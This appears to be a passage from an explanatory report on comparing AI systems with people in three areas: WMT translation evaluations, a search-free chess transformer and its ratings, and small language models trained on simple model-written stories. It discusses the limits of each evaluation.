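WMT has since changed its tests along the lines the critics recommended. For the 2025 evaluation, the organizers used whole documents originally written in the source language and picked difficult ones where they could (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Translation agencies supplied the human translations. For most language pairs, annotators marked minor and major errors and then scored each passage of roughly 100 words from 0 to 100. Many of the annotators were professional translators or linguists, but some were students or paid online crowd workers.

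Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was the clear winner. It was the best system, or tied for best, in 14 of 16 language pairs. It also matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one. The human translations were in the top group in only six of those 15.

| From English into | Human translation | Best system | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 |
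| Japanese | 89.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 |
| Czech | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | Algharb | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 |

Algharb, the winner for Chinese, is a dedicated translator with 14 billion parameters. Like most dedicated systems in 2025, it started as a general-purpose language model, which its developers then trained further on translation. These translators have had much broader training than Microsoft's 2018 system had.

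The Maasai result shows that parity can mean little by itself. Gemini outranked the human translator, but both translations scored too low to be usable, and the annotators hardly agreed with each other. Gemini's 13-point lead in Russian may also be partly due to the agency that supplied the human translation, since different agencies worked on different languages.

Scores based on errors can also miss what makes a translation good. Literary texts got the highest scores in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation without technical errors can score well even if it loses the author's voice. In an additional analysis of 40 Serbian documents, a researcher marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2 percent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 percent in Gemini's. A dedicated translation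 system had the highest share, 5.7 percent, but ranked lower because it made more errors. Gemini kept its lead in Serbian because it made clearly fewer errors than the human translator.

Automatic rankings have become less reliable now that developers train systems on the same kinds of scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a dedicated translator with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it to score well on metrics closely related to those used in the ranking. Human annotators placed it lower in most pairs, although it remained the best of the smaller open systems.

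The human lead was already shrinking before 2025. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed earlier WMT evaluations in which professionals had marked every error. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the pair, 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated passages contained at least one error.

The 2026 evaluation cannot extend this comparison. According to WMT (2026), its reference translations are machine translations that people corrected or software selected, so there are no human translations from scratch to compare with. The texts are also harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 set as much more difficult.

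In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent uses the 2026 test set to compare its new dedicated translator with general-purpose models. The translator has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them at a time. On most of the 2026 language pairs, it scored 85.6 out of 100, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. Unlike Tencent's translator, these three models reasoned before answering, which takes much more computation.

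All these scores come from AI judges, and the systems differ little on a second automatic score in the same report, with 81.1 for the translator and between 79.2 and 81.7 for the other three. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the judges behind the first score, was also one of the systems tested and received the highest score, 92.6. A general-purpose model with time to reason is therefore at least close to the best dedicated translators, but these scores are not enough to rank them.

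Another automatic ranking, in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), puts the general-purpose GPT 5.5 near the top, along with the systems Wayfinder and Lumen. The conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page describes Wayfinder as a combination of several systems with a final check, and Lumen as a model specialized in translating according to instructions.

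### The rest of a translator's job

A translator who finds an ambiguous clause in a contract asks the client what it means. They may also simplify a medical leaflet for patients, shorten a slogan to fit a package, look up a company's preferred terms, or point out a mistake in the original. Microsoft's 2018 system could do none of this because it only translated individual Chinese sentences into English. The tests that compared it with people did not cover these tasks.

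Machine translation can now partly adapt a text to its purpose. Users of general-purpose models can state the audience, tone and required terms in ordinary words, and researchers have begun to test how well the models comply. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a judge model receives the source, the instruction and the translation, and rates translation quality separately from fit to the instruction. WMT (2026) also attaches instructions to its texts and counts a failure to follow them as an error. Dedicated translation models are also gaining this ability. Tencent's team tests its models on 7,344 examples with requirements such as a fixed glossary, a given style or an unchanged page layout.

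Following an instruction is easier than working out what it should have been. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", the findings paper for WMT's 2026 task on specialist terms, makes this point in its title. A professional translator often has to work out the terms and the purpose of the text without being told.

General-purpose chat models can also explain that a source sentence has two readings, ask which one the user means, or offer both translations with a note. The WMT results do not show how reliably they notice such ambiguities, because the evaluation has no user to answer questions. In 2025, the organizers sent each model the text with a standard instruction and scored its reply as the translation, so a model that asked a sensible question would have scored lower than one that guessed.

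## A chess network that outputs moves without searching ahead

One chess network from 2024 has two ratings about 600 points apart, one from games against people and one from games against other programs. The ratings differ this much even though they are calculated from wins, losses and draws, which don't require judges.

Strong chess programs normally search ahead by trying out a move, the opponent's possible replies and their own next moves, then comparing the positions they reach. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play without searching. The networks are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The largest has 270 million parameters and estimates how good each legal move is.

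### From a board to a move

The training data came from 10 million games that people played on the chess website Lichess. Removing duplicate positions left about 530 million. Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead, spent 0.05 seconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

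Stockfish measures an advantage $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula turns this into a winning chance:

$$\text{win}\,\%=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to 59 percent, and an advantage of three pawns to 75 percent.

To choose a move, the finished system goes through these steps:

1. Software writes the position as 77 characters. Of these, 64 stand for the squares, with "R" for a white rook, "r" for a black one and a dot for an empty square. The others record whose turn it is, which castling moves are still allowed, and a few similar details.
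2. The software lists the legal moves, usually about 30, and attaches one of them to the text.
3. The network divides the scale from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal ranges and returns a probability for each. These are its estimates of where Stockfish's value for the move would fall.
4. The software computes the average value that these probabilities imply.
5. It repeats this for every other legal move and plays the one with the highest average.

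With $p_i$ as the probability of range $i$ and $z_i$ as its value, the average for move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{128}p_i\,z_i$$

Suppose there were only four ranges, with values of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 percent. If the network gave them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the move would score 60 percent.

This version assigns values to moves rather than generating them. Ruoss and colleagues also trained an imitation version, which receives only the position and returns a probability for each of the 1,968 moves that chess notation allows. It learned to reproduce the move Stockfish ranked highest, and it generates moves much as a language model generates tokens. When the team compared small networks trained on the same million games, the value version was 492 rating points stronger, partly because each position provides about 30 move values but only one top-ranked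 move. With equal numbers of training examples, the gap shrank to 252 points.

The system also gets some help during games. The text describing the position leaves out the earlier moves, so the network can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The software checks for this and resets the value of such a move to 50 percent. The network also tends to delay checkmate when it is winning, because a checkmate in three moves and one in five have the same value. If its five best moves all score above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, Stockfish chooses among them. Stockfish searches ahead, so the end of a won game may not be played entirely without search.

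### Two ratings for one network

Chess ratings predict results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected share of the points is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points predicts 64 percent of the points, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 percent.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating as 2730. In its results, the network therefore matches grandmasters at fast online chess, though some argue that people are bad at chess by any objective standard. The same network reached only 2299 in 228 games played mostly against other programs.

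Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, whereas programs play on and give the network more chances to spoil a won game. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. And the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely.

Comments from strong human players support the last explanation. At the team's request, players of national master level and above reviewed the network's games. These players described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices, some of them unsound. In one game, a human opponent failed to exploit an unsound sacrifice and blundered six moves later. When the network lost to chess programs, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. Its rating against people therefore partly reflects how hard it is for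 a person to find the right reply in a few seconds.

Ratings earned against different groups of opponents can't be compared directly. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that ratings from tournaments between programs are on a different scale from Lichess ratings against people. The network's Lichess rating against people is higher than the 2713 that its teacher, Stockfish, earned against programs at the time limit used for the training data. But when the two played in the same tournament, Stockfish was rated 412 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of 91 percent against the network.

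### Model size and amount of data

| Player | Tournament between programs | Lichess, mostly against programs | Lichess, against people | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | not tested | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | not tested | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | not tested | 1755 | not tested | 66.5% |
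| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per move | 2711 | 2713 | not tested | 99.8% |

A puzzle counts as solved only if the whole sequence of moves is right. Just 1.33 percent of the 10,000 puzzle positions occurred in the training data, so the network can't have memorized most of the answers. In Chollet's terms this is local generalization, because most of the puzzles are new positions from ordinary chess.

Larger networks did better on every measure. In the tournament, going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but going from 136 to 270 million added only 40. The largest network also has twice as many layers as the other two, so its advantage may not come only from having more parameters.

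A better design can make up for a smaller size. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a 191-million-parameter network that treats each square as a separate unit and adjusts to the geometry of piece movement. They trained it on games that the chess program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. In a tournament, the network was rated 2466 when it compared the values of the positions its possible moves led to, and 2374 when it output a move directly. Both ratings were higher than the 2299 earned in the same tournament by Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network, which evaluates every possible move. The direct version also used less than a fiftieth of that network's computation per move.

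Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. Puzzle accuracy rose with more data at every model size. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games, they no longer did.

Training on more varied positions also helped. In one experiment, common positions appeared as often as they do in real games, so a small network saw the same openings over and over. Its puzzle accuracy was 50 percent, compared with 83 percent when each position counted only once.

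### Ten million games and a grandmaster's lifetime

Nobody has a complete count of the games a grandmaster plays, but online records give a rough idea. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* covers 23 grandmasters, who averaged 8,544 one-minute games and 1,489 three-minute games. The one-minute games were 75 percent of all their bullet games, the fastest category, and the three-minute games were 98 percent of their blitz games. Their total for fast online chess is therefore about

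$$\frac{8{,}544}{0.75}+\frac{1{,}489}{0.98}\approx 11{,}400+1{,}500=12{,}900$$

This leaves out slower games, games at a real board and games on other websites. Other figures are similar. SmarterChess's *How Many Hours Of Chess Study Does It Take* lists four players who played between 2,831 and 18,106 games on Chess.com before becoming grandmasters.

The network's 10 million games are about 775 times the estimated 12,900 for a grandmaster. Even if the grandmaster's true total were 50,000, the network would have had 200 times as many.

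Counting games understates the difference, because the network received a value for every legal move in every position. A person who loses a game gets one result and has to work out which move caused the loss. SmarterChess estimates that becoming a grandmaster takes about 12,480 hours of play and study, or 20 hours a week from age 7 to 18. Reading all 15.3 billion move values in that time, which is about 45 million seconds, would mean reading about 340 per second.

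People also learn a lot from things other than games. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* followed 44,213 Chess.com players, who spent more than 90 percent of their time playing games, although deliberate practice was a substantially more efficient way to improve. Players may also learn less from each game as they gain experience. According to *Individual differences in expertise development over decades in a complex intellectual domain*, international players' skill typically approaches its ceiling after around 750 games. The comparison with the network is therefore only approximate, but no plausible correction would close a several-hundredfold gap. The larger networks overfitted on the training set of 10,000 games, which is the closest in size to a grandmaster's own total.

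The network was also trained to approximate the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, so it did not have to discover good play for itself. Human players learn from stronger players and chess programs too, but never on this scale.

A network trained on human moves shows how much learning from Stockfish's values matters. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network with 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. That is about a hundred times as many games as Ruoss and colleagues used, but without Stockfish's values. The network reached a rating of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish. This rating is on a different scale from those above, but Badanin describes the model as far weaker than the network trained on Stockfish's values.

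### Unfamiliar positions

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. The rules are otherwise nearly the same, but memorized openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on this variant, and its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own imitation network with 270 million parameters on nearly the same positions. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. Such positions can occur in real games after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, but they made up only 0.43 percent of the data. Unlike Ruoss and colleagues' system, this network received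 no list of legal moves, so it could break the rules.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
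| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network did best on puzzles, finding the complete solution to 58.8 percent of the familiar ones and 54.7 percent of the unfamiliar ones. In most other positions, it agreed with Stockfish much less often, but not every disagreement is a mistake. A game can reasonably start in many ways, and a player with three queens can often win in several ways. The artificial positions full of knights give stronger evidence of poor play, because the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 percent of the time.

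Whole games show playing strength more clearly. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play 500 games of each variant against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It won 61 percent of the points in standard chess but only 36 percent in Chess960, even though Stockfish had already played the first ten moves for both sides.

On Lichess, by contrast, the network was rated 1550 in standard bullet chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and so lose some strength in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both. This is plausible, but the two ratings come from very different opponents. The opponents' ratings averaged 1572 in bullet and 2041 in Chess960, and people were the opponents in 14 percent of the bullet games and 57 percent of the Chess960 games. The tournament is better evidence because the network faced the same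 programs in both variants.

These results give little indication of how much strength the network of Ruoss and colleagues would lose in Chess960. The two networks have the same number of parameters, but the imitation network reached a blitz rating of only 1493 on Lichess. It had a different training target and used a sixteenth as many examples per training step.

### Has the network learned the rules?

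The imitation network has clearly learned more than a list of permitted moves in familiar positions, because it almost always moved legally in kinds of positions that it had never seen. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it made four illegal moves, all attempts to move a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is to shield its own king. The puzzles included 342 with a pinned piece, so the network rarely broke even this rule.

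But the network followed the rules less reliably as the positions became stranger. Almost a tenth of its moves were illegal in the positions full of knights, even though a knight moves the same way whether there are two on the board or fifteen. The network seems to have learned a very good approximation of the rules rather than rules that hold in every position.

The value version of Ruoss and colleagues' network plays much better than the imitation version but has learned less about which moves are legal. When small networks could choose among all 1,968 moves, the imitation version chose a legal one at least 99.5 percent of the time. The value version did so in at most 10.5 percent of positions, depending on the test set. Its training data included no Stockfish values for illegal moves, so its estimates for them were meaningless. This does no harm during games, because the software offers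 only legal moves. The 2895 rating therefore shows that the network chooses very well among legal moves, but not that it could identify them by itself.

A change of goal was harder for the imitation network than a change of position. Mészáros and colleagues also had it play Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. About 96 percent of its moves were legal, but it won only 15 percent of the points against five weakened versions of a program made for chess variants. It won 76 of 250 games as Black but only 31 as White. Capturing pieces is useful in ordinary chess too, which probably helped it as Black.

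The network's input describes only the position, so nobody can tell it that the goal has changed. A person who plays chess can learn the rules of Horde from a few sentences and start aiming for the new goal at once, even if they play badly at first.

### Explaining moves and playing other games

A human player can also explain a move, teach a beginner, or point out where a friend went wrong. The network built by Ruoss and colleagues outputs only probabilities, so a person has to work out the reasons for its moves.

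Newer systems can put some of those reasons into words. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a chess network with 240 million parameters to a language model with about 3 billion. They trained the combined system, QUEEN, to recommend a move, predict how the game might continue, and explain both in ordinary English. In 32 games against chess programs, QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697 on a scale tied to Lichess.

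QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose model used as the judge, gave them 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but 2.76 for their use of chess concepts, partly because QUEEN sometimes describes tactics that are not on the board. The judge gave its own explanations 3.61 for concepts, which may be too high because it was grading itself. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test whether people learn from QUEEN.

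A later version of Badanin's chess network can also follow requests about style, as a human can, such as to castle on the queen's side and attack with pawns. With that prompt, it castled on the queen's side in 94 percent of its games against Stockfish, up from 13 percent. This widens what the system can do, but only within chess.

General-purpose language models can do a much wider range of tasks, but so far their chess ratings are lower. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which Ruoss and colleagues tested for comparison, reached 1755 on Lichess, playing mostly against programs. That is 544 points below their largest network, but impressive for a model that was not built for chess. It also solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles, compared with 56.1 percent for the move-choosing network of the chess program AlphaZero, used without search. Newer general-purpose models are better. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated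 ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, on the same scale as QUEEN's.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on chess. The models played from a text description without a list of legal moves, and four illegal attempts in a row lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest model tested. General-purpose models also played poker and Werewolf on the platform. Werewolf is a game of secret roles in which players question, accuse and deceive each other in ordinary language.

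## Stories in a small child's vocabulary from very small models

The larger chess networks played better with the task unchanged. Researchers can also keep the network small and narrow the task, as *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) did with written English. Language models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, usually became incoherent after a few words. English might be too hard for networks of that size. Or their training text might cover too much, since a network trained on Wikipedia has to store facts about chemistry and geography while it learns how sentences work.

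To tell these explanations apart, Eldan and Li needed text with ordinary grammar, simple plots and some common sense, but very little breadth. They had large language models write millions of stories for small children, then trained small networks on them. Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write coherent stories several paragraphs long.

### How Eldan and Li made the stories

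A language model that is asked for many children's stories tends to write nearly the same one over and over, even when its settings make the choice of words more random. Eldan and Li therefore varied the request:

1. They collected about 1,500 basic words, meant to resemble the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives.
2. For each story, they drew one word of each kind at random. If the list held 500 of each, there would be 500 × 500 × 500 = 125 million combinations.
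3. They added a random selection of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral.
4. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a short story that met these requirements, with instructions to use only words a three-year-old would probably understand.

One request was for a story with the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", a dialogue and a bad ending. In the story, a girl named Lily decorates her room in an ancient house, a thunderstorm comes, and the roof falls on her decorations.

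The models that wrote the stories did not keep strictly to a small child's vocabulary. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) counted about 64,000 different words in 4.9 million stories, which total about 920 million tokens. Many of these words are presumably names, word forms and misspellings, but one story picked at random describes a man who looked "reliable". *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) tested other stories by large language models and found that none of 750 stayed within the vocabulary of children aged six or younger. In a collection of real books for preschoolers, 49 did.

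### Scores against GPT-2

In the beginning of one story, Tom gives Jane some soup, she tastes it and makes a face, and the text stops at "The soup is". GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued with "too old", and in its version Tom answers that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter". A 28-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories continued with "very bitter", and in its version Tom apologizes and finds Jane some bread and cheese. Eldan and Li wrote the beginning themselves and checked that no six consecutive tokens in it appeared in the training stories.

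For a broader comparison, the researchers prepared about 50 story beginnings and had each model complete each one ten times. They told GPT-4 that a student had written the completions and asked it to grade them out of 10 for grammar, consistency with the beginning, and creativity. In the table of average grades, width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and layers are the successive stages of processing.

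| Model | Parameters | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64 | 1 million | 8 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, width 128 | 2.5 million | 8 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories, width 256 | 8.3 million | 8 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, width 512 | 28 million | 8 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| TinyStories, width 768 | 33 million | 4 | 8.43 | 9.01 | 6.89 |
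| TinyStories, width 1024 | 33 million | 2 | 8.22 | 8.52 | 6.68 |
| TinyStories, width 1024 | 21 million | 1 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.36 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 12 | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | not public | not public | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The model with 2.5 million parameters beat GPT-2 large on all three grades, though it was only about a three-hundredth of the size. (Eldan and Li did not grade GPT-2 XL.) But the test favored the small models, because GPT-2 was trained on general web text and not specifically to write for children.

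Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained networks of the same design and size on different texts, including TinyStories and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used about a billion tokens of each text, repeated ten times. They had the networks continue a story in which Lily, who loves rice, and her friend Tom find a box with a prize inside. The 33-million-parameter network trained on TinyStories wrote that a monster leaps out and carries them off, and "they never ate rice again". The network trained on web pages produced sentences such as "she must catch her own throat". It also did poorly with openings taken from web pages. So a network of this size can write connected English if its training text is narrow enough.

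### Grammar first, creativity last

As the models grow, the grades improve in a fairly clear order, with grammar first, consistency next and creativity last. The smallest model in the table does better on grammar than on consistency. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 raises consistency from 4.45 to 7.10, the largest jump in any grade. Eldan and Li also rescaled each grade so that the worst model scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 1. On this scale, the 28-million-parameter model reached 0.91 for grammar and 0.87 for consistency, but only 0.74 for creativity.

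Depth and width seem to help with different things. In a network with a single layer, each token can draw on earlier tokens only once, which makes it hard to keep track of a plot. In one test story, a girl named Lucy is stuck on top of a wall after her ladder has fallen. The single-layer model wrote that Lucy "quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy". At width 768, adding a second layer raised the grade for following instructions from 5.81 to 7.97.

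Knowledge of facts depended more on width. The narrowest model tested failed every factual prompt but sometimes kept track of the context, while the single-layer model got some factual prompts right but failed every context prompt. Eldan and Li call these findings preliminary and "only suggestive".

The better models still made elementary mistakes. The 28-million-parameter model completed one prompt by generating that people in France speak English. In another prompt, Jack offers Mary his apple for her banana, and she hands him the banana. The model's continuation had Jack give her the banana instead of his apple. The 33-million-parameter model with four layers completed both prompts correctly. But in a story where Jack's mother was out and his father was at home, it had Jack come home and greet his mother.

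All of these questions were phrased as pieces of children's stories, the only kind of text the models had seen. Eldan and Li did run one out-of-distribution test. They trained a version to follow requests, such as including certain words or following a plot summary, but left out every example that combined these two. A 33-million-parameter model still managed a request that combined them. The evidence is encouraging but modest, because this was one published example and both types of request were familiar.

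### Repetitive stories and a partial grader

The training stories are very repetitive, so a network that has learned their stock phrases has less to work out. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that 59 percent of the stories contain the phrase "once upon a time" and 17 percent contain "a little girl named".

The models did not simply copy their training stories. Eldan and Li cut off 100 of these stories after about 40 percent and had the models finish them. Most runs of four or five tokens in the new endings did not occur in the training data. The models may still have reused plots while changing the details. Eldan and Li could not rule this out because nobody has a good measure of whether a plot is new. Because the training stories are so formulaic, it seems quite likely that some of the apparent inventiveness comes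 from reused plots.

To make the stories more varied, Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, write 2 million stories in English, specifying a topic, theme, style and even first letter for each. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5 percent of them. Models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters trained on the new stories consistently outscored the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, although it came close to the best of them on grammar.

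More variety evidently does not always require a larger model, but the two sets of models also divide text into tokens differently. The TinyStories model uses 50,257 tokens, and the table of numbers that represents them brings its total size to 68 million parameters. Finke and colleagues used only 4,096 tokens, chosen to suit their stories. When they switched their largest model to the bigger set, its coherence score fell by 26.7 points out of 100. Claims about the smallest model that can write English therefore depend on how one counts parameters and divides text into tokens.

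The choice of grader is another weakness. GPT-4 wrote some of the training stories and then graded the models that had learned from them, so it may have favored its own style. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick confirmed that small networks trained on such stories write coherently, but they too used one model family, Meta's Llama, for both writing and grading. Ratings by independent human readers would be more convincing, especially for creativity.

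The small models also rely heavily on the large models that wrote their training stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already learned from vast amounts of text what a story is, how people behave in one, and which words fit together. Their stories passed on a clean selection of this knowledge, much as Stockfish's evaluations did for the chess networks. The small model's parameter count does not include that earlier learning. *BERTtime Stories* (2024) found that models trained on 100 million words of TinyStories or fewer can write stories comparable to those of models trained on the full set. This reduces the amount of text needed, but large models still have to write it.

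### Simple wording or little variety

It seems natural to credit the simple language, since children also begin with simple language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this by changing the intended reader and leaving the rest of the recipe almost unchanged:

1. They had a Llama model write new children's stories from Eldan and Li's kind of request. They called this set LlamaTales-Jr.
2. They had the same model write stories for college graduates, with required words such as "verisimilitude" and "itinerant". The selection of plot features stayed the same. This set is called LlamaTales-GRE, after an American entrance exam for graduate school.
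3. They trained networks with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting the token table, on each set.
4. Each network continued 1,000 openings that it had not seen in training, and a larger Llama model rated the coherence of the results from 1 to 100.

One common measure of how hard a text is to read, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

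Text with 10 words per sentence and 1.2 syllables per word has a grade level of 2.5, while text with 20 words per sentence and 1.45 syllables per word has a grade level of 9.3. The table compares grade level with the number of different four-token sequences in each text, a measure of its variety.

| Training text | School grade | Coherence of the text | Different four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
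| TinyStories | 2.4 | 90.1 | 88 million |
| LlamaTales-Jr | 2.2 | 89.5 | 110 million |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 9.6 | 94.4 | 161 million |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 77.4 | 574 million |

Small networks can write coherent stories without childlike wording. Networks trained on the adult stories did as well on their own kind of text as those trained on the children's stories, and they reached that level sooner, scoring above 85 after a single pass through the data. One with 33 million parameters was about as coherent on adult stories as Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model roughly 2,000 times its size.

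Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick think low variety is the deciding factor. They divide the coherence of a network's output by the coherence of its training text, so that a network is not marked down for learning from noisy web pages. If the training text were rated 80 and the output 60, the ratio would be 0.75. The ratio was close to 1 for all the model-written stories and much lower for web text, which contains far more different sequences.

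This part of the argument is weaker, because the adult stories contain almost twice as many different four-token sequences as TinyStories, yet networks learned them at least as well. The correlation comes mainly from the gap between model-written stories and web pages, which also differ in range of topics, format and quality. Variety of wording may partly be a proxy for one of those differences.

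In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) had a language model rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web text in simpler wording while keeping the topics the same. They then trained networks with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simpler version. Reducing the size of the network worsened next-token prediction less when the text was simple. But simplifying the text had also cut the number of different words from 5.2 million to 2.8 million, so reduced variety could also explain this result.

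Training on the simpler text did not make the networks better at understanding language. After extra training on seven comprehension tasks, the smallest networks averaged 67.1 percent with the simple text and 67.4 percent with the original, and the largest averaged 70.8 and 71.2 percent. Without that extra training, networks trained on the original text did better on some questions about the world. On a set of easy science questions, for example, networks with 256 million parameters got 42.1 percent right after training on the original text and 38.8 percent after training on the simple text.

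When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick swapped the openings, networks trained on adult stories became much less coherent at continuing children's stories, and vice versa. Given the story about Lily and the prize, the 33-million-parameter network trained on adult stories soon brought in her "Instagram blog" and a day "while out as a bird". A person who can write fiction for college graduates can also write a few plain sentences about a girl and a box, but training on the harder stories did not prepare these networks for the easier ones.

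### From toddlers' stories to elementary school

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) widened the training text from toddlers' stories to what American children learn up to fifth grade, at about age 11. They filtered educational web pages by vocabulary, reading level and subject matter, which left 88 billion tokens, nearly a hundred times as much text as TinyStories. No large language model wrote text for the dataset, although one helped to label examples for the filter.

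Li and colleagues trained networks with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this filtered text, and control networks of the same sizes on unfiltered pages. The smallest filtered network did better than its control on elementary-school mathematics. They attribute this to the absence of algebra and calculus, which would have taken up some of its limited capacity. The advantage disappeared at the larger sizes. Filtering therefore helps mainly when a network has limited capacity, as Eldan and Li had suspected of small models trained on Wikipedia.

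Greater size did not make up for missing subjects either. All three filtered networks solved almost no eighth-grade problems, while larger controls did better than smaller ones. Li and colleagues found that further training that included advanced problems improved the 5-billion-parameter network only modestly, and that showing it worked examples did not help beyond fifth grade. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, the network answered that it is "a cat with two faces".

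### Writing for a three-year-old

The vocabulary of TinyStories is that of its intended readers. Three-year-olds do not write stories several paragraphs long, so adults write such stories for them. When asked to guess the age of the "student" behind one story by a 28-million-parameter model, GPT-4 chose 10 to 12. That guess is the closest this work comes to a comparison with people. Neither Eldan and Li nor Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared the models' stories with stories by children or professional authors, so they did not establish a functional match with either.

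A three-year-old has abilities that a story test does not measure. The child can recognize soup, ask for more, notice that it is too hot, and start using a new word after hearing it a few times. The story model was trained on "soup" only as a token among other tokens, and it learns no new words once its parameters are fixed. Even the reduced training set of 100 million words is more than a three-year-old has heard.

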